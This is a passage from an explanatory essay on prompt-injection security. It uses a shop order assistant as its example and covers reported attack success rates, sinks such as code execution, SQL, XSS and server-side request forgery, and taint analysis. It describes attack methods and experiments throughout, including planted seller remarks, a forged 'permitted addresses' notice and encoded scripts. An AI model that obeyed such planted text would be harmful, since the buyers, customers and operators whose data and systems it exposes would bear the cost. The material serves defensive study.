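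The rotation clearly matters, because giving injected text the embeddings of instructions, with everything else unchanged, made the model carry out almost twice as many injections. Yet many injections still worked with the rotation in place, even though a classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer. The model had perfect information about which text was data, but unlike a database, it had to learn to act on that information, and it learned to do so only most of the time.

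ASIDE also requires the application to know in advance which text is data. A seller's remark is easy to classify, but the customer's question is harder. The ASIDE paper leaves long conversations and rankings with more than two levels for later work.

### How often injections succeed against recent models

Commercial models have improved a great deal since the SEP tests of 2024. Some system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and known risks, now include success rates for prompt injection. VentureBeat reports figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

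| Model and date of figures | What the test measured | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Attacks in a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Attacks while the model operates a graphical interface, without extra safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | Adaptive attacks in coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
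| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The same | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Direct attacks written by GPT-Red, an OpenAI model trained to attack other models | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, August 2026 | Indirect attacks through emails, web pages, files and other material | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |

These numbers are not a reliable ranking of the models. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but has a worse figure for coding, probably because the attacks were stronger rather than because the model is weaker. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

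In the graphical-interface test, attackers' success depended heavily on the number of attempts. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without Anthropic's additional safeguards and still 57.1% with them. If every attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded about 98% of the time after only 20 attempts. Attacks therefore seem to fail almost every time in some situations and succeed quickly in others. A single average hides this difference, and an attacker who finds a vulnerable situation can return to it.

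For the order assistant, the gap between direct and indirect attacks matters most. Direct attacks succeeded once in 2,000 attempts (0.05%), and indirect attacks roughly once in 27 (3.77%). The two tests used different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that sellers' remarks deserve at least as much attention as customers' questions. A seller who can write remarks on hundreds of orders also has hundreds of attempts. Neither rate is the probability that a real shop will be breached, which also depends on how many people attack it, how skilled they are and what the assistant can do.

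### The inseparability theorem

All of these rates are above zero, except in one narrow test. Pant and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. Their inseparability theorem of June 2026 states that when a model passes trusted and untrusted text through the same embeddings and layers, as ordinary models do, no mechanism working only inside the model can guarantee perfect protection.

The proof starts with the question of whether a model can tell where text came from. Suppose someone picks a hidden state, with equal chances that it belongs to trusted or untrusted text, and an ideal observer has to guess which. The observer's best strategy is to name the source that produces this state more often. This goes wrong only to the extent that both sources can produce the same states, and the smallest possible error is

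error = (1 − TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of hidden states. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The error is 50% at a distance of 0, which is no better than tossing a coin, and 1% at a distance of 0.98. It is zero only at a distance of 1.

Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text enters the model's calculation through attention, and that an attacker can express the same content in an unlimited number of ways, such as by translating it or changing its encoding. Training can cover only finitely many of these versions, so good behaviour on them can't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

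What they want to guarantee is a property called semantic-faithful control. Write s for the trusted instructions and u and u′ for two untrusted texts with the same meaning. The property requires that

control(s, u) = control(s, u′)

where "control" covers decisions such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool. The model may react to what a customer asks, but not to how she happens to encode it.

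The theorem is limited because its formula gives an error above zero only if trusted and untrusted hidden states overlap. Embeddings do overlap, since a word has the same embedding wherever it occurs. But the model makes its decisions in later layers, where hidden states also depend on context, and there the overlap is an assumption. Pant and colleagues support it with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing 300 texts from collections of system prompts with 300 user messages. The distance between the two groups, measured as maximum mean discrepancy, was 0.61 at the first layer measured, rose to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at the last. The formula uses a different kind of distance, so these values can't be put into it, and they don't show whether the distributions overlap.

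ASIDE, which Pant and colleagues cite as an early example of the separation they call for, is a difficult case for the theorem. Its classifier results suggest that a model can identify the source of text with almost no uncertainty, yet injections still succeeded against it. The error in the formula is therefore a poor guide to the success rate of attacks, because a model can recognise where text came from and still follow instructions in it.

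The proof also has a gap. Pant and colleagues show that training on finitely many texts can't guarantee correct behaviour on a new one. They then conclude that the behaviour "fails" on some pair of texts, which doesn't follow, because a model without a guarantee may still get every case right. They have shown only that testing and training can't certify a model as perfectly safe, and the same limit applies to nearly anything a program learns from examples.

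Semantic-faithful control also isn't quite the same as freedom from prompt injection. If the order assistant obeyed a seller's request for the buyer's history however it was worded, its decisions would be consistent, but the attack would succeed every time. An assistant that answered a customer's question in English but refused it in Welsh would violate the property without any attack. The difference also appears in Pant and colleagues' own test of five known injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both models refused all five, though the injected text did change the length and framing of their replies. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't strictly violate their property.

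Even if the theorem holds in full, it rules out perfection but not a very low failure rate. A distance of 0.9999 would leave an error of 0.005%. But an attacker will search for text that looks trusted to the model rather than send average text. Pant and colleagues expect the distance to shrink and the error to approach 50% as attackers put in more effort, but they don't prove it. The success rates in the system cards are better evidence on this point, and they show that developers can lower the rates but repeated attempts raise them again.

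The theorem doesn't apply to models that process trusted and untrusted text separately and let the two interact only through a restricted interface. It also doesn't apply to models whose attention can't pass from untrusted text to the parts that make control decisions, or to applications in which separate software makes those decisions. For instance, if the shop's own code determined where the assistant may send email, the theorem wouldn't apply to the choice of address.

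*The Defense Trilemma* (April 2026) proves a related result about defences that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Such a defence can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and always turns similar prompts into similar rewrites. Roughly, a prompt on the border between safe and unsafe is very similar to some safe prompts, which the defence leaves unchanged, so it must leave the border prompt unchanged too. The proof doesn't cover defences that can reject a prompt, as many can.

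### What a perfect boundary would leave open

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes it as an open research question whether anyone can build a model that provably keeps instructions and data apart. Even such a model could cause harm by relying on false data. Suppose a seller's remark contains no instruction, only a false statement that the buyer has changed her email address, and the new address it gives is the seller's own. The buyer then asks the assistant to email her order history to her current address. The model treats the remark only as information, as it should, and puts the seller's address into the tool call.

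## How a model's output turns into harm

In that example, the model only produces a tool call containing the seller's address, and the shop's email function sends the message. The model's text does no damage until something acts on it. In its account of a flaw in Vanna AI, a tool for querying databases in plain language, the security company JFrog argues that an injection carries much less risk when the model isn't connected to anything that can act.

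Even when the output only goes to a person, some risk remains, because people also act on what they read. A customer who is wrongly told that her parcel is lost may order the item again. A program, though, acts on the output at once, usually before anyone has read it.

### The sinks that model output reaches

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to an existing weakness rather than creating a new one. That weakness is in a component, such as a database engine or a browser, that was never safe to feed with untrusted text.

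*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components from the AI field. Five researchers checked whether each attack depended on a language model, and only 41 did. Most of the others were ordinary flaws in the surrounding software. The table sorts the 41 by what acted on the model's output.

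| Where the output goes | Example in the order assistant | Classical flaw it resembles | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that the application executes | The program that adds up prices | Code injection | 20 |
| A database query | A query on the order table | SQL injection | 7 |
| A tool or other privileged action | The call to the email function | Command injection, request forgery, missing access checks | 7 |
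| A web page | The reply in the customer's browser | Cross-site scripting | 4 |
| Code that parses the output | The code that reads the tool call | Unsafe parsing | 3 |

Just over half of the 41 had the highest severity rating, "critical", a larger share than in the groups of vulnerabilities the researchers used for comparison. The paper's abstract and body differ on how much larger. The count covers open-source components, not finished products like the order assistant, and includes only flaws that somebody found and published.

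### Generated code

Code injection is a flaw in which a program runs an attacker's text as code. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for companies and public authorities, describes a web application that solves maths problems by running programs that a model writes. An attacker who steers the model could make it write a program that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, had a maths component of this kind. It asked the model to turn a question into Python code and then ran that code, so anyone who could ask a question could try to run their own code on the server. The flaw is listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-29374. LangChain's developers fixed it by replacing Python with a library that evaluates only numerical expressions. The component lost little functionality, because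 arithmetic doesn't require access to files or the network.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, looked for the same pattern in 11 frameworks. RCE stands for remote code execution, or running code on somebody else's machine. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts from functions that execute code (the sinks) and works backwards through their callers until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. It found 51 such call chains, 44 of which could run arbitrary code.

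The researchers identified 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. For 17 of the 20, a prompt was enough to trigger the flaw. Thirteen have CVE numbers credited to the study. The usual cause was that the framework executed code from the model without checking it. A few frameworks restricted the code, but the restrictions had gaps.

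Liu and colleagues then tested 51 public web applications that used the vulnerable functions or appeared to. A model can make up a plausible result for a program that never ran, so they first asked each application for calculations that models of the time couldn't do unaided. Twenty applications passed, which suggested they really executed code. Sixteen of those 20 also ran the researchers' system commands, and another application ran their SQL, for a total of 17 successful attacks. In 14 cases the researchers could take lasting control of the server, and in four they could obtain full administrator rights.

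The success rate of one in three doesn't apply to applications in general, because the researchers chose likely targets, many of them experimental projects. The 34 failures aren't evidence of good security either, because thirteen of those applications malfunctioned, ten couldn't run code at all, and only two had effective protection against generated code. Those two ran the code in the user's browser instead of on the server.

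An attacker who controls the server can also harm later users by rewriting the application so that it gives them false answers or quietly copies the account keys they enter. The researchers showed this on copies of applications that they ran themselves.

### Database queries

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues studied chatbots that have a model write SQL in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023). They built a job-advertising site with LangChain and GPT-3.5 and let the chatbot's database account read and change every table, so the instructions in the prompt were the only safeguard. They repeated each attack 30 times.

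With LangChain's standard prompt, the chatbot deleted a table, changed a record and listed every user's details whenever the researchers asked. They then added instructions that forbade changes to the database and, in a separate test, instructions that limited answers to the current user's data, a rule nearly the same as the order assistant's. They found a way around each rule that worked in all 30 runs.

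Two further attacks came through the text of a job advertisement, much like the seller's remark. One made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. It succeeded every time when the chatbot could run only one query per question, and 60% of the time when it could run several. When someone asked an ordinary question about jobs, the other attack made the chatbot replace a user's email address in the database, a step towards taking over the account.

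The researchers repeated the attacks on six other models. Five of the seven models were reliable enough for both kinds of chatbot, and nearly every attack worked on all five. The exception was the email replacement, which failed on GPT-4 and left visible traces or got stuck on PaLM 2 and Llama 2. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026 without success, but they didn't try to improve the attacks.

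The effects are the same as those of SQL injection, but the model writes the entire query, so there is no original structure to protect. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that parameterised queries are still needed for individual values but can't secure a query whose structure comes from the model.

Pedro and colleagues also tested defences on a bookshop application with a chatbot. Giving the chatbot a read-only database account stopped the deletions and changes. Rewriting each query so that it returned only the current user's rows stopped the leaks, and took less than two milliseconds on average. Neither measure stopped planted text from falsifying an answer, because the query that fetched the text was legitimate. Only a second model that inspected the query results before the first model received them caught that attack. The researchers consider it a partial defence, since an attacker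 can try to inject instructions into the second model too.

### Web pages

An application that inserts a model's reply into a page as HTML is vulnerable to cross-site scripting. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe how the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in 2024 on DeepSeek's chat service. The page treated the model's reply as HTML, so a script in the reply could read the token that kept the user logged in. The attacker's message contained the script in encoded form, so a check of incoming messages for script code could have missed it. The model then decoded the script, and the browser received it in plain form.

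If the order assistant's page had this flaw, a seller's remark might be enough to exploit it. The model would only have to repeat the remark in its answer to the buyer.

### Outgoing requests

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker can't reach. Companies often let internal services accept any request from the same machine because they assume only trusted programs run there. An assistant that fetches web addresses may break this assumption.

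To measure the risk, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a test concert site. Its assistant has one tool, which fetches a web address and returns the contents. An administrative service on the same machine can list and delete users but accepts requests only from that machine. The researchers asked the assistant to fetch an internal address in four direct attacks, and in a fifth, indirect attack they planted the request in a concert review that the assistant would later read. In April 2026 they ran each attack ten times on each of seven models.

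The table gives the number of successes in ten trials. The first four rows show direct attacks with a basic prompt. The last row shows the planted review with a stricter prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and instructed the model to refuse all others.

| Attack | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 Coder 480B | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-oss 120B | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
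| Detect an internal service | 10 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Read user records | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Change records | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Change records, empty response | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted review, stricter prompt | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter prompt stopped all four direct attacks on every model, but the planted review still worked on Llama 3.3 every time. The review was written to look like an official notice that the list of permitted addresses had grown. Since the list existed only in the prompt, no other part of the application could detect that the notice was false.

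With the basic prompt, the planted review had worked in six of ten trials on Llama 3.3 and five of ten on GPT-oss. Because Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also added text to the review to overcome the stricter prompt, their results don't support their inference that the stricter prompt strengthened the attack on Llama. Each set of ten trials also took place in a single conversation, so earlier replies could influence later ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, explained its refusals at length early in one set but gave nearly one-word answers by the end. Ten successes in a row are therefore weaker evidence than they would be in separate conversations.

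Even so, the models differ greatly. The application was identical in every test, and it let the assistant fetch any address. An operator could have run these tests with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, seen no problem, then switched to a cheaper model and exposed the user records.

### Commands and lookups in tool calls

A tool can contain a classical flaw of its own. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite CVE-2025-5277, a flaw in a tool for managing Amazon's cloud services. The tool put the model's text into an operating-system command in a way that let the text add a second command. Developers often run such tools on their own computers, where an outside attacker can't reach them directly. But an attacker can plant instructions in a file that a coding assistant reads, and the assistant may then pass the extra command to the tool.

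Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also describe a case, which a security researcher wrote about in November 2025, where a real shop's chatbot lacked an even simpler check. It accepted an order number in ordinary language and looked up the order without checking whose it was. The numbers followed a predictable pattern and the chatbot didn't limit how many anyone could try, so the researcher obtained other customers' email and delivery addresses. The developers of the order page make the same mistake when they forget the condition on the customer number, and the remedy is the same. The lookup function must search only the signed-in customer's orders, whatever number the model passes to it.

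Some tool calls write to an assistant's memory, which the assistant uses in later conversations. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian sketch a case in which a malicious web page uses the victim's logged-in browser to store a false payment address in that memory. Nothing happens until the victim asks the assistant for payment details, perhaps weeks later. The weakness that lets the page write to the memory is well known in web security, but the delay makes the cause harder to trace.

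### Evidence that these are ordinary flaws

Nearly every case so far is a known type of vulnerability with a known fix, which suggests that this is ordinary application security. If so, developers need only treat a model's output like input from an untrusted user.

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mentioned language-model software. The advisories covered 99 types of weakness from MITRE's catalogue, and the researchers found no new type of coding error specific to language models. Code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each.

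They then randomly sampled 100 advisories on packages used with language models and labelled each with OWASP's risk categories for language-model applications. Forty-four involved the supply chain, meaning components from outside the application. Twenty involved excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model too much power to act, and 18 involved prompt injection. Thirty-seven had more than one label. In a recurring combination, an attacker's prompt influenced the arguments of a tool call, the application failed to check them, and the tool could run commands. MITRE's type describes only the faulty line of code at the end of such a chain.

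Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, reach a similar result by matching nine of OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications to entries in MITRE's catalogue. The exception is misinformation. One of the entries they use, CWE-1427, is specific to prompt injection, so the catalogue has changed somewhat.

These studies show that familiar coding errors cause many of the published flaws in language-model software, but they can't show that these errors cause most of the harm. An advisory lists a defective package and its affected versions. If a business gives its assistant too much access and every package works as documented, there is no defective package to list. A study of advisories will therefore miss such cases, which would count against the claim that coding errors cause most of the harm.

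### Where checking the output works

Treating output as untrusted gives firm protection when the application needs only a limited kind of output.

For web pages, the remedy is to encode each reply before inserting it. The application replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes for displaying them, so the browser shows a script as text instead of running it. As with a parameterised query, nobody has to recognise the attack. The application must encode the text at the last step before display, as a flaw in the chat program ChuanhuChatGPT illustrates. Ma and colleagues gave the flaw to an automated repair tool, which cleaned messages in the function that normally prepared them. Messages that had already been through the function skipped the cleaning, so the attack still worked. The developers had instead restored cleaning in the component that displays every message. If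 the shop wants replies to include links or images, it needs further rules, because loading an image sends a request to whatever address the reply contains.

The application can check tool calls against a schema, which specifies the fields a call must have and the values each field may take. The order assistant's email call could have a field for the message but none for the address, which the shop's own code would look up in the customer's account. TicketOracle's designers recommend the same approach for web requests, where the model chooses a concert and the application builds the URL. However, a value that the schema permits can still be wrong. If the schema allows refunds of up to £50, an attacker may still be able to get a £49 refund they aren't owed.

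Developers can write the database queries in advance and let the model choose one and fill in the values. One query might add up a customer's spending on a category of goods between two dates. The model supplies the category and the dates, and the application takes the customer number from the login. A customer who takes complete control of the model can then learn only about her own spending. As with the order number on the order page, the values the model supplies can't change the query itself.

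These measures work even if the injection succeeds, so they are more dependable than instructions in the prompt. The TicketOracle results show that the effect of such instructions varies from model to model.

Developers still have to apply them correctly. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair tools and models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, on the 41 vulnerabilities. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the vulnerabilities, about 11 percentage points less than for other flaws in language-model software. Depending on the tool, 27–44% of failed repairs kept the application working but left an attack possible, and another 11–25% stopped the attacks but broke legitimate uses.

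A flaw in LlamaIndex, another framework, shows how a repair can break legitimate uses. LlamaIndex ran SQL from a model on a database engine with a command for opening other database files, which an attacker could use to create files on the server. An automated repair rejected any query containing the command's name, which also blocked harmless queries with similar words. The developers instead configured the engine to refuse the action itself, so their fix doesn't depend on how the query is worded, and ordinary reading still works.

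### When any program may be the correct output

All of these measures leave less to the model, but the shop built its assistant for questions its developers hadn't foreseen. With twenty fixed queries, the assistant could answer the question about pruning tools if one of them covered spending by category. It couldn't answer a customer who asked whether her parcels arrive later in wet months, or which of her purchases she tends to return.

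If the product's purpose is to run whatever analysis a customer asks for, the correct output could be any program. The application can check that the output is valid Python, but a schema that allows any valid program also allows one that copies the whole order table. Ray and Ligatti's broader definition of injection doesn't help either, because it would flag every program the assistant writes.

Checking a generated program for suspicious behaviour is better than checking only its form, but it can still miss harm. A warehouse manager may need a program that prints the name and address of everyone who ordered last month, to make delivery labels. If the application runs the same program for a customer, the result is a data breach. Whether the program is harmful depends on who asked for it and what that person is allowed to see, and neither can be determined from the code.

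Developers can reduce the difficulty if a weaker interpreter is enough for the task. LangChain's maths component could do without Python because its users wanted only arithmetic. Developers could perhaps remove the order assistant's network access, since analysing past orders doesn't require it, but the assistant must still be able to read the orders. Checking output protects an application to the extent that its developers can describe in advance what it should do. Beyond that, protection depends on what the program can reach while it runs, which a sandbox limits, and on what the assistant has permission to do.

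### The confused deputy

The problem of permission is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its optional debugging output.

The compiler kept statistics on its use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to the system directory where the statistics were stored. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The steps were as follows:

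1. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file with that name for writing.
2. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did.
3. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

The customer had no permission to touch the billing file and didn't break into anything. The operating system applied its rule correctly, and the compiler put the output where the customer had asked. *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides on the case, explains that the compiler could write to the customer's files on the customer's authority and to the system directory on the company's. When it opened a file, nothing recorded which authority it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

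The order assistant is in the same position. Suppose a customer gets it to list last month's buyers. The model writes a program that does what the request says, and Python runs it correctly. The database confirms that the assistant's account may read those rows. The application displays the result with every special character properly encoded. The customer now has a list of strangers' addresses, but a tester who checked each component against its documentation would find no fault.

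TicketOracle's designers chose request forgery for their experiment because it shows this pattern clearly. The assistant can reach an administrative service that the attacker can't. In every trial the attacker supplied the internal address, much as Tymshare's customer supplied the name of the billing file, and the model only had to pass it on.

On the ordinary-security view, this leak is a familiar kind of fault. The shop gave a component more authority than the person using it, which MITRE's catalogue calls missing authorisation. The problem existed before language models, and the shop can prevent this particular leak by having the database check the customer's permissions instead of the assistant's.

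In Hardy's compiler, the customer could misdirect the authority only through the name of the debugging file, and a programmer who understood the problem could find the place in the code where this happened and change it. In the order assistant, any wording in the question can influence any use of the assistant's authority, because the model's actions depend on the text as a whole.

The seller's remark is harder to defend against because it works even if the assistant can read only the buyer's rows. If the shop lets the buyer send her own orders to other people, a check on that permission would pass too. The assistant uses only the buyer's authority, but it uses it for the seller. Limiting the assistant to its user's permissions, which would have protected Tymshare's billing records, therefore isn't enough.

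### The comparison with a deceived employee

People sometimes compare an assistant in this position to an employee deceived by a fraudster. Both have access that the attacker lacks, and false text can lead either to misuse it without intending harm. A clerk who found the false change of address in the order file might well have emailed the history to the seller too. TicketOracle's planted review, which claimed that the rules had changed, resembles a forged memo from head office.

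The comparison also suggests sensible precautions. Employees can be fooled, so companies use controls that don't depend on recognising a particular fraud, such as restricting who can open which files, requiring a second signature on large payments and confirming changes of bank details by telephone.

The comparison with a clerk works less well for text that gives instructions. A clerk who finds a remark on an order saying "send this customer's file to me" knows that it comes from a seller and that sellers don't give her instructions. She might be fooled about who wrote it, but she wouldn't obey it just because it was phrased as a command. The experiments with role tags suggest that models can make this more basic mistake, since their internal representation of a text depends partly on how it sounds.

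A clerk who receives the same strange request forty times will probably become suspicious and tell a colleague. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals got shorter within one conversation, which may look similar, but an attacker can start a new conversation with no history unless the operator keeps records across conversations and acts on them. The attacker can often reuse a successful attempt on every copy of the assistant, at any hour, whereas a fraudster who fools one clerk still has to fool the next.

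## Why the threats cannot be listed in advance

In threat modelling, developers list the ways someone might attack an application and decide what to do about each. This works well for the order page but much less well for the order assistant.

### A threat model for the order page

Developers usually begin with a data-flow diagram. It shows the people and systems outside the application, the programs inside it, the places where it stores data, and arrows for the data that moves between them. The diagram for the order page needs only a browser, a web application and a database. They also draw trust boundaries, which are lines where data arrives from someone the operator has no reason to trust. One runs between the browser and the application, and another between the outside sellers and the database that holds their remarks.

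The developers then go through the diagram with a checklist. A common one is Microsoft's STRIDE, whose letters stand for six kinds of threat.

| Kind of threat | Example on the order page | What the shop does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | A thief uses a customer's stolen cookie | Makes cookies expire and sends them only over encrypted connections |
| Tampering | A customer's text changes the query | Uses a parameterised query |
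| Repudiation (denying an action) | A customer denies having cancelled an order | Keeps a log |
| Information disclosure | A customer types a stranger's order number | Adds a condition on the customer number |
| Denial of service | Someone submits thousands of lookups a minute | Limits lookups per customer |
| Elevation of privilege | A script in a seller's remark runs in an administrator's browser | Encodes remarks before displaying them |

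Taint analysis automates part of this work. A tool marks every value from an untrusted source as tainted, then traces it through the code to see whether it can reach a sink. The order page has five such sources: the order number, the two dates, the cookie and the stored remarks. It has two sinks, so there are at most ten pairs of source and sink to check.

The application reads the order number from the form, runs it through the validation function and passes it to the query as a parameter, so the tool reports no problem. If a developer had pasted the number into the query's text, the tool would report that line. When a value passes through a function whose code the tool can't read, the tool uses a dataflow summary, a short description of which inputs influence the function's output. For example, a function that removes spaces passes the taint on, while one that returns today's date doesn't.

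A team could fill in all six rows and still miss a threat, such as the order for minus two spades. But when developers think of a threat, they can usually find the line of code where they need to stop it.

### The same exercise for the assistant

The assistant's diagram has three more boxes, for the model, the Python runtime and the email function. All six kinds of threat still apply, and the developers can name a harm for each, but they have more trouble saying what would cause it. Under information disclosure, they could write only that some question or remark might lead the model to write some program that prints rows it shouldn't. This is because the arrow from the model to the Python runtime can carry any Python program, while the arrow into the database on the order page carries an order number and two dates.

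"Open-ended" can mean four things here. Attackers can word an attack in endless ways. Their text can reach a sink by paths that don't appear in the code. Generated code and combined tools can have effects that nobody planned. The model's behaviour can change after the developers finish testing. The case for calling the threats open-ended is stronger in some of these senses than in others.

### Endless wordings

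If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, an attack of 50 tokens has 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, possible wordings. As Damianakis and Psounis point out, no person or program could try them all.

Classical inputs are practically endless too, so that number is weaker evidence than it seems. A search box that accepts 200 characters, with about 100 choices for each, allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. The shop can still make it safe with a parameterised query, because SQL's grammar sorts all those inputs into a few kinds. Under Su and Wassermann's definition, an input either fills one permitted node of the parse tree or it doesn't, and the database treats every input that does as a value. A developer who has dealt with each kind has therefore dealt with every string. Working out the kinds can be hard for complicated programs and is provably impossible for some, a limit that also affects input filters.

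Nobody knows of a comparable way to sort prompts. Sorting them by what they ask for doesn't work, because a model may obey one version of a request and ignore another. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the same theft succeeded far more often when the model treated the injected command as the user's text.

The closest thing to a list so far is PIAtlas, a taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026. It sorts attacks by how the attacker builds the text around a request. They held the request fixed, identified six other parts of the text that an attacker could change to make the model comply, and made each one a class. For example, a seller who wants a buyer's order history might claim in the remark to be the shop's manager, which is social engineering, or format the remark to look like part of the developers' instructions, which is structural spoofing.

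The table gives the share of attack templates in each class, first for thirteen published benchmarks and then for LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. One attack can belong to several classes.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
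| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 8% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis compared their six classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. Of these, 779 fitted at least one class. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the way the text arrives. No category required a seventh class, but Damianakis and Psounis present the number six as a hypothesis. A new class would have to appear in at least three independent sources and, for instance, work through a part of the text that the six don't cover.

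The comparison is weaker support than it looks from the numbers. An attack that fits none of the other five classes goes into instruction manipulation by default, so a new kind of attack might not stand out. The taxonomy also covers only injected instructions. It does not cover the seller's false notice that the buyer has changed her email address, because that notice contains no instruction.

The classes are useful for finding gaps in tests. Four benchmarks that researchers often use to evaluate defences for AI agents each cover only two to four classes, and none includes scenario framing. Obfuscation is rare in the benchmarks but appears in more than two thirds of the competition attacks. A defence could therefore do well on a benchmark and still be weak against the attacks people use against real defences.

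But PIAtlas can't be used like a grammar to predict how a system will treat an input. A database treats all inputs of one kind alike, whereas two attacks in the same class can have opposite results. Nearly every LLMail-Inject template in the sample used instruction manipulation, but only about 2% of the distinct submissions to that competition and one other succeeded.

Damianakis and Psounis suspect that successful attacks form a small number of dense groups, and that the right numerical representation of text would reveal them. Their first results are mixed. They had a program cluster the benchmark templates without using the labels. Within a benchmark, two templates with the same techniques landed in the same cluster 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates with different techniques. Across benchmarks, templates with the same techniques shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared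 with 15% for random pairs. The clusters reflected technique within each benchmark, but differences in wording between benchmarks kept similar attacks apart.

### Paths that do not appear in the code

Taint analysis has trouble as soon as a path goes through a model. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, describe a call to a language model as

o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ])

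The application inserts values into the developers' prompt template and passes the result to the model. In the order assistant, one of these values is the customer's question. To determine whether the question can reach the Python runtime, a taint-analysis tool needs a summary of how data flows through the model, but there is no source code from which to derive one. Two widely used tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, never mark the model's output as tainted, so they miss every attack that passes through it. A tool could instead treat all model output as tainted, but this would produce many false alarms.

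Xu and colleagues' model, PRISM, replaces the missing summary with labels based on inputs and outputs. They took prompts from real Python applications, filled in plausible values, ran the prompts and paired each value with the output, which gave them 8,119 pairs. They classified the pairs by how much of the value survived in the output. The language model may copy the value word for word, reword it, compress it, reduce it to a signal such as a score, or leave no trace of it. They also distinguished between prose, structured data and output that a computer can execute.

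This produced 15 labels, and a review of 200 pairs added ten more. The labels include "translation", "binary decision" and "code snippet". Three language models applied them to all the pairs with an agreement score of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four labels mean that the value had no effect on the output: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the necessary abilities, or refused on policy grounds. This gives two rules:

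A value p is reachable unless all its labels are among these four.

The output o is tainted exactly when at least one reachable value is tainted.

An ordinary taint analysis can then continue from the model's output. About 7% of the pairs had only "no effect" labels, so a tool can ignore those values.

The researchers tested the method on 353 pairs of an inserted value and a sink, taken from 62 files. Three reviewers judged that in 110 of these pairs, an attacker who controlled the value could influence what reached the sink. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of dangerous pairs that the method found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

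| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all model output as tainted | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask GPT-5.5 about the whole path | 69.4% | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Ask DeepSeek about the whole path | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM with DeepSeek | 69.7% | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| PRISM with GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

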